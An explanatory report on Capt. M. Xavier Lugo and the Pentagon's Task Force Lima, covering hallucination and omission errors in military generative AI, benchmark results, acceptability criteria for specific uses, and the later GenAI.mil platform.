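# Capt. M. Xavier Lugo on hallucination, reliability and human responsibility in military generative AI

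## Who Lugo is and what Task Force Lima was asked to do

Capt. M. Xavier Lugo of the U.S. Navy commanded Task Force Lima, a temporary Pentagon group that studied the military use of generative AI between August 2023 and December 2024. In interviews and public talks, he argued that service members should learn the technology's limits by trying it on suitable tasks. He also told them to be skeptical of its output and said they remain accountable for how they use it.

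Generative AI is software that produces text, code, images or other media in response to a prompt. Most of Lugo's remarks concern large language models (LLMs), which are trained on very large amounts of text to process and produce language. OpenAI's ChatGPT, released in November 2022, made these models familiar to the public. An LLM writes by predicting, piece by piece, which words are likely to come next. The resulting text is often true, but this basic procedure doesn't check it against a record. An LLM can therefore produce a hallucination, which is output that it presents as fact but that is false or has no basis in its sources. For example, a clerk who asks which regulation covers a travel claim may get the number of a regulation that does not exist, worded as confidently as a correct answer. *The Pentagon just launched a generative AI task force* (Defense One, 2023) says the models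 "sometimes lie," which is a little misleading because lying requires an intention to deceive.

Lugo came to AI from logistics. He described his career during a March 2024 appearance at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, transcribed in CSIS's *Scaling AI-enabled Capabilities at the DOD* (2024). He had spent close to 30 years in the Navy as a supply officer. He had a degree in mechanical engineering and was also an operations research analyst, someone who uses mathematics to work out how an organization should use its people and equipment. Just before he moved into AI, he was replacing more than 200 old logistics computer systems for the Navy. DefenseScoop's *Task Force Lima chief gives first look at DOD's vision* (2023) reports that he had written code since high school and quotes him as saying he was "very familiar" with how AI works. His interest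 was still practical, and he talked far more about workflows than about the inner workings of models.

Lugo warned about unreliable output, but by 2024 he also had a second job that made him responsible for getting AI into use. He was a division chief in the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which housed the task force, and ran a portfolio there called Alpha 1. It offered shared services, starting with the labeling of training data, to military programs that wanted to build AI. When Gregory Allen, the moderator at CSIS, suggested that Lugo's mission was to make life easier for offices that wanted to add AI, Lugo agreed.

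### The mandate

Deputy Secretary of Defense Kathleen Hicks announced the task force on August 10, 2023, in a memorandum to senior Pentagon leaders, the Department of Defense's *Establishment of Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023). She wrote that the new models generated content with a detail and "apparent coherence" that once required a human author, and that they brought both opportunities and "significant new risks." The task force was to "develop, evaluate, recommend, and monitor" generative AI across the department. Hicks listed five aims:

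- speed up promising projects;
- bring scattered research efforts into one community of practice;
- evaluate solutions across doctrine, training, personnel, policy and the rest of the military's organization;
- educate the workforce and build a culture of responsible use;
- coordinate the department's dealings with other agencies, foreign partners, universities, civil society and industry.

CDAO chaired the task force, and five other Pentagon offices, including those for policy, acquisition and intelligence, had roles in it. "Lima" is the military code word for the letter L, and Lugo explained at CSIS that the planners were at first thinking mostly of LLMs. They widened the subject to generative AI before Hicks signed the charter but kept the name.

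Craig Martell's office, CDAO, led the effort, and Lugo was the task force's "mission commander," the title CDAO (2023) gave him in its launch-day announcement. Early coverage can make it unclear who was in charge. Defense One billed its August 2023 interview with Martell, then the head of CDAO and previously head of machine learning at the ride-hailing company Lyft, as a conversation with the task force's leader. Martell's remarks need to be kept separate from Lugo's. Lugo told DefenseScoop that the two had "geek sessions" and did not always agree on "the theoretical stuff," though he did not say where they differed.

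The origin of the task force's 18-month deadline is less certain than later accounts suggest. Hicks set no end date in the two public pages of her memorandum, though the attached charter may have, and Federal News Network noted at the time that the Pentagon's announcement gave none either. She did set deadlines for particular products. Interim guidance was due within 45 days, according to DefenseScoop's *Defense Department stands up generative AI task force* (2023). Breaking Defense's *Pentagon launches 'Task Force Lima' to study generative AI for defense* (2023) reported that an assessment of possible uses was due by the second quarter of fiscal 2024, which ended in March, and a plan for governance and oversight one quarter later. The 18-month limit appears in DefenseScoop's September 2023 interview with Lugo. At CSIS he credited it to Hicks and approved of it, saying that without a limit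 the group would "start studying this problem forever."

The Pentagon closed the task force in December 2024, about two months before its planned eighteen months would have ended in February 2025. CDAO's *Task Force Lima Executive Summary* (2024) recommended ending it as an independent unit and dividing the remaining work among permanent offices. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon sunsets generative AI task force, launches rapid capabilities cell* reported that a new group, the AI Rapid Capabilities Cell, took over carrying out the task force's recommendations.

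### Learn, accelerate, guide

Lugo divided the work into three parts. In DefenseScoop's *Inside Task Force Lima's exploration of 180-plus generative AI use cases*, an interview from about November 2023, he described them as phases, each supplying material for the next. By March 2024 he was calling them "lines of effort" and treating all three as continuous, though the first had received most of the attention at the start.

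The task force learned by taking an inventory of use cases, the specific tasks for which military units proposed to use generative AI. Authorized personnel entered them through an online portal. Submissions came from junior enlisted personnel as well as from Strategic Command, which runs the nuclear forces, and Lugo's staff sorted them by the capability each one called for. The staff also asked companies what products they were building. Lugo told the CSIS audience that the department was now only "a week to two weeks" behind the state of the technology, referring to what his staff knew about. Getting the newest tools onto closed military networks was harder, and he said in the same session that he had put that challenge to industry.

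To accelerate, the task force helped units whose projects lacked money or access to a model. It worked with the military's Global Information Dominance Experiments and planned "sandboxes," closed environments in which personnel could try approved tools. The sandboxes mattered a good deal to Lugo's case because people need somewhere safe to use a tool if they are to learn its limits by using it. They were slow to arrive. In February 2024 he expected one within 30 days, according to GovCIO Media's *Pentagon Generative AI Task Force Releasing New Exploration Tool Soon*. Some weeks later, in DefenseScoop's *Task Force Lima preps new space for generative AI experimentation*, he said only "soon" and mentioned the lag between Congress passing a budget and the office being able to spend it. That December Radha Plumb, who had succeeded Martell at CDAO, told reporters that the first two of several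 cloud sandboxes would open in mid-January 2025. The task force had closed by then, and these may not have been part of the same project.

The "guide" work was to turn all this into documents covering risk assessments, ways to reduce errors, test methods, cybersecurity and classification rules. Lugo's team would compile them for the CDAO Council, a senior body that could then decide what became policy.

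### What the task force could not do

In her memorandum, Hicks limited the task force to offering guidance and recommendations "for the relevant policy-making bodies to address." DefenseScoop reported in its November interview that the group had no authority to publish official guidance on the use of generative AI. Task force staff drafted the 2023 interim guidance, for instance, but CDAO's leaders had to approve it. The arrangement was the same the following summer, when Plumb said the task force was "providing its recommendations up to me," as quoted in Defense One's *The Pentagon's generative-AI task force is trying to answer a lot of questions* (2024).

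Lugo also could not hold the armed services to his own view of how much to experiment, because any service could adopt stricter rules than the Pentagon's. In the autumn of 2023 the Space Force temporarily stopped its personnel from using web-based tools such as ChatGPT, citing data security. Lugo told DefenseScoop that he had known of the order beforehand and would have had no reason to try to change it. He saw no conflict, and formally there was none, since the order concerned public websites and he too wanted military data kept off them. But he also believed that people learn these tools by using them, and the order kept Space Force personnel from using the ones that were easiest to reach.

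Lugo endorsed a further limit, that CDAO would put models to use rather than build them. "We're not here to build models," he told DefenseScoop in September 2023. "We're here to operationalize them." He left open then whether the department might later commission its own models, and even whether it would adopt the technology at all, saying its mind was "not necessarily made up yet." Six months later, at CSIS, he mentioned in passing that the department had decided to apply generative AI, and he said that the handful of companies already building large general-purpose models should keep building them. By his estimate, such a model cost about half a billion dollars and then needed constant refreshing. He did not rule out smaller models for particular purposes, and Hicks had told reporters the previous autumn that some parts of the department had already adapted existing models to their own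 data.

A department that does not build the underlying models can do little to stop them from hallucinating in the first place. It can press its suppliers to improve the models, adapt them or add other software around them, choose which tasks to use them for, and train the users. Lugo's public advice was almost entirely about these measures.

### How much demand there was

The task force had collected about 180 use cases by November 2023. The figure was still "more than 180" in February 2024, and in late March Lugo put it at "close to 230." He led a core staff of roughly 15. Close to 500 contacts elsewhere in the department helped as a side duty or followed the work "from the bleachers," as he told DefenseScoop.

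These figures count requests, which might describe a tool already in daily use or an idea nobody had tried. Describing the first 180 to reporters, Hicks said generative AI could help "with oversight" in debugging software, speeding up the analysis of battle damage and summarizing documents. She added that it would be premature to call most of the projects operational. At CSIS, Lugo pointed out that the list was limited by the imagination and knowledge of the people who had filled in the form.

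In February 2024 Lugo estimated that in roughly 60% of cases "all [DOD personnel] are asking for is a chatbot," as quoted in Nextgov's *DOD's generative AI task force looks for 'blind spots'*. On a base of 180, that would be a little over a hundred requests. He gave this rough estimate at a conference, without a breakdown. If it is about right, the most common request was also difficult to make safe, because a general chatbot answers in free text on any subject the user raises, and a tester cannot foresee all the ways it might go wrong.

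### The public record

Nearly everything Lugo is known to have said on the subject dates from the nine months after the launch. The earliest is a prepared statement in CDAO's announcement of August 10, 2023, about setting priorities and avoiding duplicated effort. DefenseScoop then interviewed him in September 2023, around November, and in the spring of 2024, after the CSIS event. The articles quote him at length, but the reporter chose the quotations, and several of the clearest statements on hallucination and checking are her paraphrases.

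Lugo spoke at CDAO's data and AI symposium in Washington on February 22, 2024. Nextgov and GovCIO Media both reported his main point, that people can learn the tools' limits only by using them. Because these are press reports of a speech, they may contain small errors in wording. GovCIO Media reports that Lugo called experimentation a path to "confidence" and, in the next sentence, that he said people will not get "competent" without using the tools, though he may have said "confident."

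The CSIS transcript of March 26, 2024 is the best source because it preserves his answers at length and in order, including false starts. The last substantial item is a Defense Mavericks podcast, *Task Force Lima's Mission and Challenges with Captain Manuel Xavier Lugo*, dated April 16, 2024. One of its chapters is titled "Don't be scared of technology, be skeptical," which fits what he said elsewhere but may be the producers' wording.

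Lugo spoke in mostly friendly settings. The podcast's host was a colleague at CDAO, Allen had worked at the Pentagon's earlier AI center, and in DefenseScoop's interviews Lugo explained his plans more than he had to defend them. Nobody in the published exchanges pressed him on whether human checking works or what error rate he would accept.

He appears once more that month, in an 81-second video from a military hackathon, Taranto's *Capt. Lugo Part 1 Interview at BRAVO 11 Hackathon* (2024). The video is on the Air Force's website, with a credit to CDAO. Defense One still named him as the task force's leader in July 2024, but quoted only his February remarks. No public statement by him on generative AI from 2025 or 2026 has been found, so his views on the much stronger models of those years are unknown.

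## Whether hallucination must be solved before the military uses language models

In September 2023, Lugo treated hallucination as a fault that industry should help correct. That month, the task force held an Industry Challenge Day, for which more than 220 people from companies and universities had registered. Lugo told DefenseScoop that his staff had found "gaps" in the technology, including hallucination, and that the military would have more uses for it if industry closed them. This is a weaker claim than saying the military could not use the technology until the gaps were closed.

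He wanted to know how the department could get around hallucination, measure it and protect against it. He didn't elaborate in the interview, but the clerk with a travel claim illustrates each question. An office can get around hallucination by giving the model work in which an invented fact would do little harm, such as shortening a letter that the clerk wrote and will reread. To measure it, the office can ask the model travel questions whose answers are already known and count how many it gets wrong. To protect against it, the office has to stop wrong answers before anyone acts on them. A program could, for instance, reject any regulation number that does not appear in the official index.

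Lugo invited three sorts of remedy and said he would take "any of those or all of those." One is a better model, which would give the clerk the right regulation more often or indicate when it had no answer. Another is a system built around the model, such as retrieval. Software searches the current regulations, passes the relevant passages to the model and displays them beside the answer so that the clerk can compare the two. Col. Matthew Strohmeyer, who ran experiments at CDAO, described a tool with checkable sources at CSIS in March 2024. Retrieval can still fail if the search turns up a superseded rule or the model misinterprets the right one. The third remedy, a "mitigation process," is a rule about how people work. For example, the office might require the clerk to open the cited regulation before approving a payment, which helps only if clerks do it.

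A month earlier, Martell had told Defense One that researchers inside and outside the Defense Department still did not know what automatic mitigation of hallucinations would look like.

### The email missing from the summary

In February 2024, Lugo gave an example of a different kind of error, the omission of important information. Some units wanted a tool to summarize their email so they would not have to read all of it. "That sounds great," he said, according to Nextgov, "until the summary misses that one email" ordering you to a meeting with your boss.

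This is an omission, and everything in the summary may still be true. If the summary includes a meeting that nobody called, the officer can check that sentence by looking for the email behind it. But suppose the summary makes six correct statements, each with a link to its email, and the order to attend the meeting is in a seventh email. The officer could open all six links and confirm every statement without learning of the order. Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026) write in *COVERAGE-TRACE* that missing information leaves "no output span to inspect." Linked sources therefore do little about omission. The officer could find the missing email by reading the whole inbox, but then the tool would save no time.

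Small error rates add up over a full inbox. If the tool had a 1% chance of missing any given important email (an invented rate) and the misses were independent, it would have about a 37% chance of catching all of 100 important emails (0.99 to the 100th power) and a 63% chance of missing at least one. To bring that second figure below 5%, the tool could miss no more than about one important email in 2,000. Real misses probably would not be independent. For example, a model might regularly pass over very short messages, and its misses would then come in clusters. People miss emails too, so the fair comparison is with an officer skimming the same inbox in a hurry. Lugo gave no miss rate for the tool or the officer.

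Some of the better evidence on omissions comes from hospitals, which already use models to summarize patient records. *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* (Kahl, Frieden and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which ten physicians commented on 147 AI summaries. They reported missing information 46 times and hallucinated or erroneous information 5 times. One summary left out a patient's evaluation for a kidney transplant, although a source note mentioned it. These counts exclude any errors the physicians failed to notice. The tool also ran on the original GPT-4 from March 2023 and could take in very little text at once. *OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and colleagues, 2026) cites an evaluation of GPT-4 with a smaller imbalance, in which 47% of emergency department summaries had omissions and 42% had hallucinations.

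Lin and colleagues also tested a newer model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, on 25 hospital admissions. They had trained software on thousands of older summaries, written by clinicians, to predict which sentences in a patient's record a clinician would include. For each new admission, the software ranked the sentences by importance, and a language model checked which of the top 100 were missing from the AI summary. Two doctors reviewed the ten highest-ranked candidates for each summary. At least one doctor confirmed an average of 5.6 of the ten as clinically meaningful omissions. When a language model judged importance instead, the figure was 3.3. The method is a system remedy in Lugo's sense, and it can find omissions because it starts from the patient's record. A military version would need similar data on which emails officers had treated as important.

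Karkehabadi and colleagues tried another method, in which they replaced one fact in a meeting transcript with a plausible alternative and measured how much this lowered the probability a model gave the same summary, on the theory that a big drop means the summary contains the fact. On 80 pairs of summaries, one with the fact and one without, the method scored between 0.76 and 0.83, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The best rival method scored 0.64. But a simpler version fell to about 0.6 once they corrected for changes in wording that didn't affect the meaning. The method also requires someone to name the fact to look for, and an officer who hasn't heard of the meeting can't do that.

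### Output that may be secret or invented

At the same February 2024 symposium, an audience member asked Lugo about models that unintentionally reveal classified information by combining unclassified data. DefenseScoop's *CDAO developing ‘classification guide’ for large language models* reports that he could not officially call it a problem yet but was fairly confident that it was one in theory. Individually harmless pieces of information about a unit might together show where the unit would be and when, and a model can combine them much faster than a person. But he also doubted that a user could trust such output to be classified, or tell "if it's real or not."

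A language model might give a ship's sailing date that it either inferred from scattered public information or made up. A user who can't tell which may pass on a real secret, thinking it was invented, or plan around a false date. Most users can't check the answer against its source because they aren't allowed to open the record that contains the true date.

### How long the generals would have waited

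Two retired generals, Jack Shanahan and Michael Groen, took a stricter position in April 2023, four months before Hicks set up the task force. Each had led the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, which CDAO later absorbed. In Breaking Defense's *Pentagon should experiment with AIs like ChatGPT — but don’t trust them yet*, Shanahan called hallucination "a showstopper for intelligence," and Groen said practical use was "still years away."

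They had seen the problem when ChatGPT wrote their biographies. It described Shanahan as a fighter pilot, an Air Force Academy graduate and an adviser to the AI company DeepMind, none of which was true. The newer GPT-4 version gave him two children who did not exist. His official biography was available online. These models date from early 2023, so their mistakes are poor evidence about current ones. The example still shows why intelligence is the hardest case. The false career details were plausible for an Air Force general, so a reader who didn't know about Shanahan would have had little reason to doubt them.

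The article sums up the generals' advice as experimenting soon, with caution and training, and using the systems seriously "when and if the hallucination problem can be fixed." That condition is the reporter's wording, and Shanahan's own comments were less restrictive. He said government inaction worried him more in the short term, and that he would rather give users the tools within set boundaries and learn from their feedback. He expected the first sensible uses to be in personnel, budgeting and logistics. Groen was more cautious and wanted the department to concentrate on older, specialized kinds of AI, then add generative AI on top when it was ready.

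Lugo could have agreed with nearly all of Shanahan's advice. He favored learning by use, but he also told his February 2024 audience, according to GovCIO Media, that he did not want to be "reckless" or use the tools on things they were not ready for. But in Breaking Defense's version, serious use depends on a fix to the technology as a whole, while Lugo was willing to decide task by task how well a model had to perform. The task force's final summary supported his approach. CDAO wrote in December 2024 that the technology "will never be perfect" and that leaders should deploy it only where it was well suited.

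Lugo's claim about learning through use needs a qualification, because users learn only from the errors they notice. In his own email example, an officer who relies on summaries for months may never find out what they left out. Even a deliberate check has to be fairly large. If testers plant 100 important emails and the tool reports every one, its true miss rate could still be as high as about 3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. They would need about 300 without a miss to lower that limit to 1%. Casual use would not have been enough to measure this, but Lugo did plan for some kind of measurement, since the sandboxes were to collect metrics and, he hoped, include test tools.

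### Why models hallucinate

Whether it makes sense to wait for a fix depends partly on what causes hallucination. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, trace it to two stages of a model's development. They returned to the argument in a *Nature* paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), noting that even state-of-the-art models still hallucinated.

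In the first stage, pretraining, a model learns to imitate a huge body of text. Kalai and colleagues prove that a model fitted to such text in the standard way will produce some falsehoods even if the text contains none. They show that its rate of false output is at least roughly twice its error rate on an easier task, telling true statements from false ones. The model makes many errors on that task when no pattern separates true statements from false ones, as with the birthdays of obscure people. For facts of this sort, the rate of false output is at least about the share of facts that appear only once in the training text. If 20% of the birthdays appear just once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthday questions wrong.

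Developers then train the model further, partly to remove such errors, and Kalai and colleagues attribute the errors that remain to how tests are graded. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know," so even a model with a 10% chance of being right scores better on average by guessing. Of ten popular tests they examined, nine gave no credit for admitting ignorance. They propose that test makers state a penalty for wrong answers in the instructions. If a wrong answer loses nine points, guessing raises the model's average score only when it is more than 90% likely to be right, since a 90% chance of gaining one point balances a 10% chance of losing nine.

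On this account, hallucination is inevitable only for models that have had no further training. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a plain-language summary of the paper, explains that accuracy will never reach 100% because some questions are unanswerable, but that a model can decline to answer when it is uncertain. The fix the generals hoped for is possible in principle, though it would leave more questions unanswered. Retrieval helps but doesn't eliminate hallucination, because the usual grading still rewards a guess when the search finds nothing conclusive. Declining to answer also doesn't prevent omissions. Nobody had asked the email tool in Lugo's example about the meeting, so it had no question to decline.

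### Error rates in 2026

Recent tests show that models differ in how reliably they recall facts. The benchmarking company Artificial Analysis tests factual recall in fields such as law, health and software engineering. In late 2026, its *AA-Omniscience v1.1* showed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 with the highest accuracy, at 68%, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon with the lowest "hallucination rate," at 4%. The hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers as a share of all the questions a model did not answer correctly, so a model that answers almost everything can have a high rate even if most of its answers are right.

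Claude Fable 5.1 got 68 of every 100 questions right and about 22 wrong, according to a rough calculation from the published scores. Gemini 4 Carbon, which had the best overall score, got about 59 right and only about 5 wrong, and gave a partial answer or none to the rest. Gemini would probably be safer for intelligence work, even though it got fewer questions right. Artificial Analysis had removed questions that had become too easy, so everyday error rates are likely to be lower. Even so, hallucination was still common enough in late 2026 that anyone waiting for it to disappear before using language models would not yet have started.

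Progress has also been uneven across tasks. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) reports how often five models invented the names of software packages, the ready-made components that programmers install, in about 40,000 outputs each. Invented names made up between 3.6% (Claude Haiku 4.5) and 5.0% (GPT-5.4-mini) of all package names. The best model in an earlier study, GPT-4 Turbo, had already reached 3.6% in 2024. Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4-mini are small, cheap models, and none of the five was among the strongest of late 2026. Invented names are dangerous because an attacker can publish malicious software under them. A program can catch many of these errors without any improvement in the model by looking up each name in a public registry, but the lookup fails once an attacker has registered the name.

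*EmailBench* (Singh, Uniyal and colleagues, 2026) came closer to Lugo's email case. It tested eight model configurations on 206 office tasks in an invented mailbox of 65 messages, with a calendar and contacts. The best, Claude Sonnet 4.5, passed 33.5% of the tasks, although 99.7% of its individual commands ran without an observed failure. It passed 36% of the tasks in the category for reading messages. The newest model tested was GPT-5.5, so these results may understate what the best models could do by the end of the year. Each configuration ran only once, and 54 tasks called for tools or data that the researchers had not supplied, though excluding those tasks lowered every score. Many of the tasks were also more complicated than summarizing an inbox. Before relying on a summary alone, an officer would need to know how often it misses messages, which these pass rates don't measure.

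## Which military uses he considered acceptable

To decide task by task, Lugo needed to know how well a task had to be done and how well a given model did it. He told DefenseScoop in November 2023 that CDAO's leaders had asked the task force to work out both for each use case or group of use cases. He called the required performance the "acceptability criteria" and the scale of what models could do the "maturity model." If a unit wanted summaries, for example, the task force would set a value for summarizing and then look for a model that reached it.

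He compared this to self-driving cars. "The road conditions will be our acceptability criteria," he said, and the car's level of self-driving ability represents the model's maturity. A car that drives itself well on a dry highway may be unfit for a mountain road in snow, so whether it is good enough depends on the road.

Suppose a base newsletter can tolerate one bad summary in 20 and an intelligence office can tolerate one in 2,000 (both figures are invented). A model that gets one in 200 wrong is acceptable for the newsletter but not for the intelligence office. If the next version gets one in 4,000 wrong, the intelligence office can start using it under the same criteria.

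The comparison works less well for a general chatbot. Unlike a driver, who can see the snow, a chatbot user can go from an easy question to a dangerous one without any sign that the conditions have changed, and the answers will look equally polished.

Martell took the same approach to computer vision. He told SecurityWeek that the department had to determine "the precision we are willing to accept for the use case" and then build and test against it. But CDAO's public summary of the task force's work doesn't specify acceptable levels of precision, though the full report may. The 2023 interim guidance left that decision to the military's component organizations. According to DefenseScoop's *New interim DOD guidance ‘delves into the risks’ of generative AI*, the organizations were to document the risks of each use, justify the risks they accepted and plan how to reduce the rest.

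### His own examples

Lugo's least risky example was a chaplain writing a sermon. He said at CSIS that chaplains could use a publicly available tool for this with "no issue." The model might make an embarrassing mistake, such as inventing a quotation or attributing a verse to the wrong book, but the chaplain knows the subject and has to read every word before giving the sermon, so has a good chance of catching it. A memorial service needs more care because the text may include personal data, which the interim guidance prohibited putting into public tools.

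He also saw a use for public models in writing first drafts of documents that weren't about operations. An error that the author catches takes only a little time to fix. Authors are good at spotting a sentence that misstates what they meant, but less good at spotting a plausible date or statistic that the model added. A missed error, such as a wrong date, matters less in a thank-you letter than in a contract.

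Another project answered questions about personnel policies and procedures. A sailor who gets a wrong answer about parental leave might miss a deadline or lose pay. The harm is usually limited to one person and can often be put right, but that person may not notice the mistake because they don't already know the rule. A personnel clerk could catch it if the request goes through one, and a link to the regulation would also help. CDAO (2026) has since announced that GAMECHANGER, its search tool for more than 50,000 defense policy documents, would move to the department's main AI platform in June 2026. CDAO said the tool often cut research from months to hours, but gave no error rate.

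Lugo told DefenseScoop in the spring of 2024 that the Air Force had already connected its aircraft data so that a maintainer could ask to see last week's performance of a particular pump. In a typical tool of this kind, the model turns the question into a database search and software draws a graph from the records. The graph may show accurate numbers for the wrong pump or week, and a maintainer who relied on it could leave a failing part in an aircraft. The maintainer could catch the error quickly if the screen displayed the aircraft, part number and dates searched, and a physical inspection might catch it later.

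Lugo was most excited about letting a fighter pilot tell a cockpit display what to show instead of working through menus, a use he expected to get to "in the future." If the pilot asks to see the fuel level and gets a map, the mistake is obvious and wastes a second or two. But if the pilot asks the display to hide civilian traffic and it also hides a hostile aircraft, nothing on the screen looks wrong. The pilot may have only seconds to notice, there may be nobody else to check, and the error could be fatal. By Lugo's rule, this display would have to meet a far higher standard than a sermon, even though both depend on a model understanding plain English.

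### The wild, the zoo and the cages

Lugo also sorted tools by where they ran. At CSIS he called everything outside the Pentagon the "wild," the department itself the "zoo," and closed spaces within it the "cages." Chaplains could work in the wild. For combat forces, he mostly wanted tools that could run in the zoo or a cage, especially on the more restricted networks, though the newest models were still in the wild.

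Running a model in a cage, on a closed network, keeps an officer's deployment schedule off a company's public servers, but it doesn't make the model's answers about that schedule more accurate. The answers may be worse if the caged version is older. A cage can make answers better if it gives the model access to military records that it couldn't otherwise search, but the improvement comes from the records. The department's security ratings don't measure accuracy either. Vincent (2026), in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*, explains that Impact Level 5, the rating for the current tools, covers the storage and processing of sensitive unclassified data.

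A cage can also limit the harm from mistakes, as long as nobody acts on the output or relies on it. Lugo wanted people to use real military data there to test hypotheses, such as whether a tool would speed up a given workflow.

### The GIDE IX logistics trial

The closest thing to a public test of his approach took place in March 2024, during the ninth Global Information Dominance Experiment (GIDE IX). Strohmeyer described it at CSIS about a week after it ended. Logistics staff from several combatant commands (the headquarters that direct U.S. forces in a region or a specialized field) had to recommend a way of moving supplies in very little time. One group had a generative AI tool that displayed its sources so that users could check for hallucinations, while the other worked without it.

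The design was sensible because it compared people doing a realistic job with and without the tool. Strohmeyer called it a "single blind" test but did not say who was blinded. Participants would have known whether they had the tool, so perhaps the people judging the recommendations did not know which group had written them.

When Allen asked how helpful the model had been, Strohmeyer replied that generative AI was "proving to have a lot of value" for certain uses. He then talked about two different tasks, finding changes in road networks from open sources and writing first drafts for commanders. He gave no figures for the logistics trial, such as the number of participants, the time each group took or the share of plans that would have worked, and he didn't say whether anyone opened the sources. The trial therefore shows that the military could run such a comparison with its own staff, and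 that the officer in charge was pleased with generative AI more broadly, but not that the tool produced better plans or that the sources prevented errors.

In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI*, an official says that AI produced more plans, and did so more quickly, but that a person still had to judge whether each one was viable.

### From low-risk work to orders for machines

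In both of his 2023 interviews with DefenseScoop, Lugo said the task force was concentrating on "low-risk mission areas." That November, Hicks said that most commercial systems built on language models were not yet "technically mature enough" to meet the department's ethical principles for AI, a requirement for operational use.

At the February 2024 symposium, someone asked Lugo whether language models could control autonomous weapons such as military drones. The Washington Times (2024) reported that he declined to answer, citing the need to protect sensitive information. He did say that "plain language talking to machines" was the most basic use of the technology and that it applied to "anything," including drones. His refusal is not evidence that such a project existed or that he approved of one.

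The interaction can fairly be called "basic", but its risk depends on the request. Asking a drone for its battery level and ordering it to attack may take equally short sentences, but a misheard question about the battery can simply be asked again. Lugo told DefenseScoop that the military was already using generative AI in this third category, which for him included writing code, with humans in the loop, but he would not say where. He was more definite about his own office's work on autonomy, saying at CSIS that it was supporting perception, or how a machine interprets data from its sensors, and leaving the command and control of vehicles to the offices that develop them.

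### What the task force concluded

CDAO's December 2024 summary listed problems that should affect where the military used generative AI: hallucination, the difficulty of explaining a model's output, security weaknesses and limited testing methods. For uses critical to safety or security, CDAO wanted users to understand a system's capabilities and limits before deploying it. It recommended more pilot projects with embedded test teams, plain-language guidance on limits, and instructions for low-risk experiments. CDAO intended these trials to give the department a deeper understanding "before enterprise-wide deployment."

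CDAO was cautious about the order of events, but it considered a wide range of possible uses. CDAO's *AI Rapid Capabilities Cell* lists fifteen areas that the task force had identified for pilots. Seven are administrative, including human resources, procurement and legal analysis. The other eight are military and include intelligence, command and control, and "uncrewed and autonomous systems." By then the task force was looking far beyond low-risk work, although listing an area for pilots is different from approving it for routine use.

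### GenAI.mil

A year later the department, which President Trump had by then given the secondary name Department of War, launched a department-wide generative AI platform called GenAI.mil. It opened on December 9, 2025, with a government version of Google's Gemini, to more than three million service members, civilian employees and contractors. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told all of them to start using it "immediately" (Lopez, 2025, *Hegseth introduces department to new AI tool*). OpenAI's ChatGPT Mil and a government version of Grok joined the platform on August 31, 2026.

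Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said in June 2026 that the department had gone from 80,000 AI users in December to 1.5 million people using AI "every day" (DefenseScoop, *1.5M people use GenAI.mil, Pentagon CTO says*, 2026). The daily figure is probably too high, since CDAO said eleven days later that 1.6 million people had ever used GenAI.mil. Use has clearly grown since then. In September, Graham reported a top Pentagon official's figure of more than 2 million users in one week (*GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*, 2026).

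The Department of War broadly describes ChatGPT Mil as a tool for "document-heavy unclassified work," including planning, policy, logistics and administration. An official told Nextgov (*The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*, 2026) that people who prefer one model for a certain task can use it. Under Lugo's rule, the choice would instead depend on test results for that task.

The department's outer limit is the law. Neowin's *OpenAI to deploy custom ChatGPT version for US military* reports that the safeguards are meant to support "all lawful uses." Vincent reports that Anthropic's Claude is missing from the platform because the Pentagon refused the company's request for a contract that ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and use in connection with lethal autonomous weapons. A use may be lawful even if the model does it badly, as when a chatbot gets a weather analysis wrong.

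Lopez reports that the site told users from the start to double-check everything, and that online training was available. But in DefenseScoop's *The era of GenAI.mil is here* (2025), service members and officials complained that they had received no formal training or comprehensive guide. One defense official said that the tool drew on stored web pages by default, which the official called "catastrophic for accuracy," and that most users wouldn't know they could turn this off. Google replied that the platform used retrieval and pointed to a document on how it selected sources. By June 2026, 50,000 people had signed up for training, about 3% of the number of users Michael gave, and there was a waiting list.

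No published evaluation appears to measure how accurate GenAI.mil is at any military task. In June 2026, the Pentagon's inspector general began following up on earlier AI recommendations, but none of the five past reviews listed in DoW OIG's *Follow-up Evaluation on Artificial Intelligence Recommendations* (2026) was of the platform. Officials have mostly offered anecdotes. In DefenseScoop's *Pentagon uses GenAI.mil to create 100K agents* (2026), Jacob Glassman, a senior research official, recalls a short-staffed team that used it for a report to Congress and called the result its best in five years. He added that there would not necessarily be "cold, hard metrics" for efficiency gains. That may be reasonable for time saved, which is hard to measure across a huge workforce, but it is less so for errors, because testers can give a model a few hundred questions with known answers.

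### Broad access or task-by-task approval

Michael argues for broad access because people were already using these tools in their private lives, but at work the rules were unclear and they had nowhere obvious to go. "We just blew through that," he said. Some personnel were already using commercial models for military paperwork, so a secure platform probably keeps some sensitive data off public sites, which is why the task force had recommended expanding secure tools. With broad access, people also find uses that a central office would miss. An infantry corporal told DefenseScoop that the tool had suggested points he hadn't considered for his company's standard procedures, though he stressed that it needs fact-checking. Getting approval for each such document would take longer than writing it.

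Michael also compared the rules for AI to those for a web browser. The comparison works for forbidden searches but less well for errors, because a browser shows a page that somebody else published, while a chatbot writes a new answer that may have no author to consult. Michael was closer to Lugo when he said the department was starting with simpler uses and would move to more demanding ones as it gained experience and had the right policies in place.

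The case for approving uses task by task is that mistakes in routine paperwork can endanger people. Personnel asked DefenseScoop whether they should use GenAI.mil for the risk assessment of a rifle range or the weather analysis for a drone flight. Both are short unclassified documents, like a thank-you letter, but omitting a hazard from either could get someone killed. One senior enlisted leader in the Air Force refused to use the platform until somebody told him which workflows it was for. Air Force officer Michael Perry makes a similar distinction in *Trust but Verify* (2026), which finds language models already useful for routine staff work but argues that more analytical and operational roles require new standards of trust.

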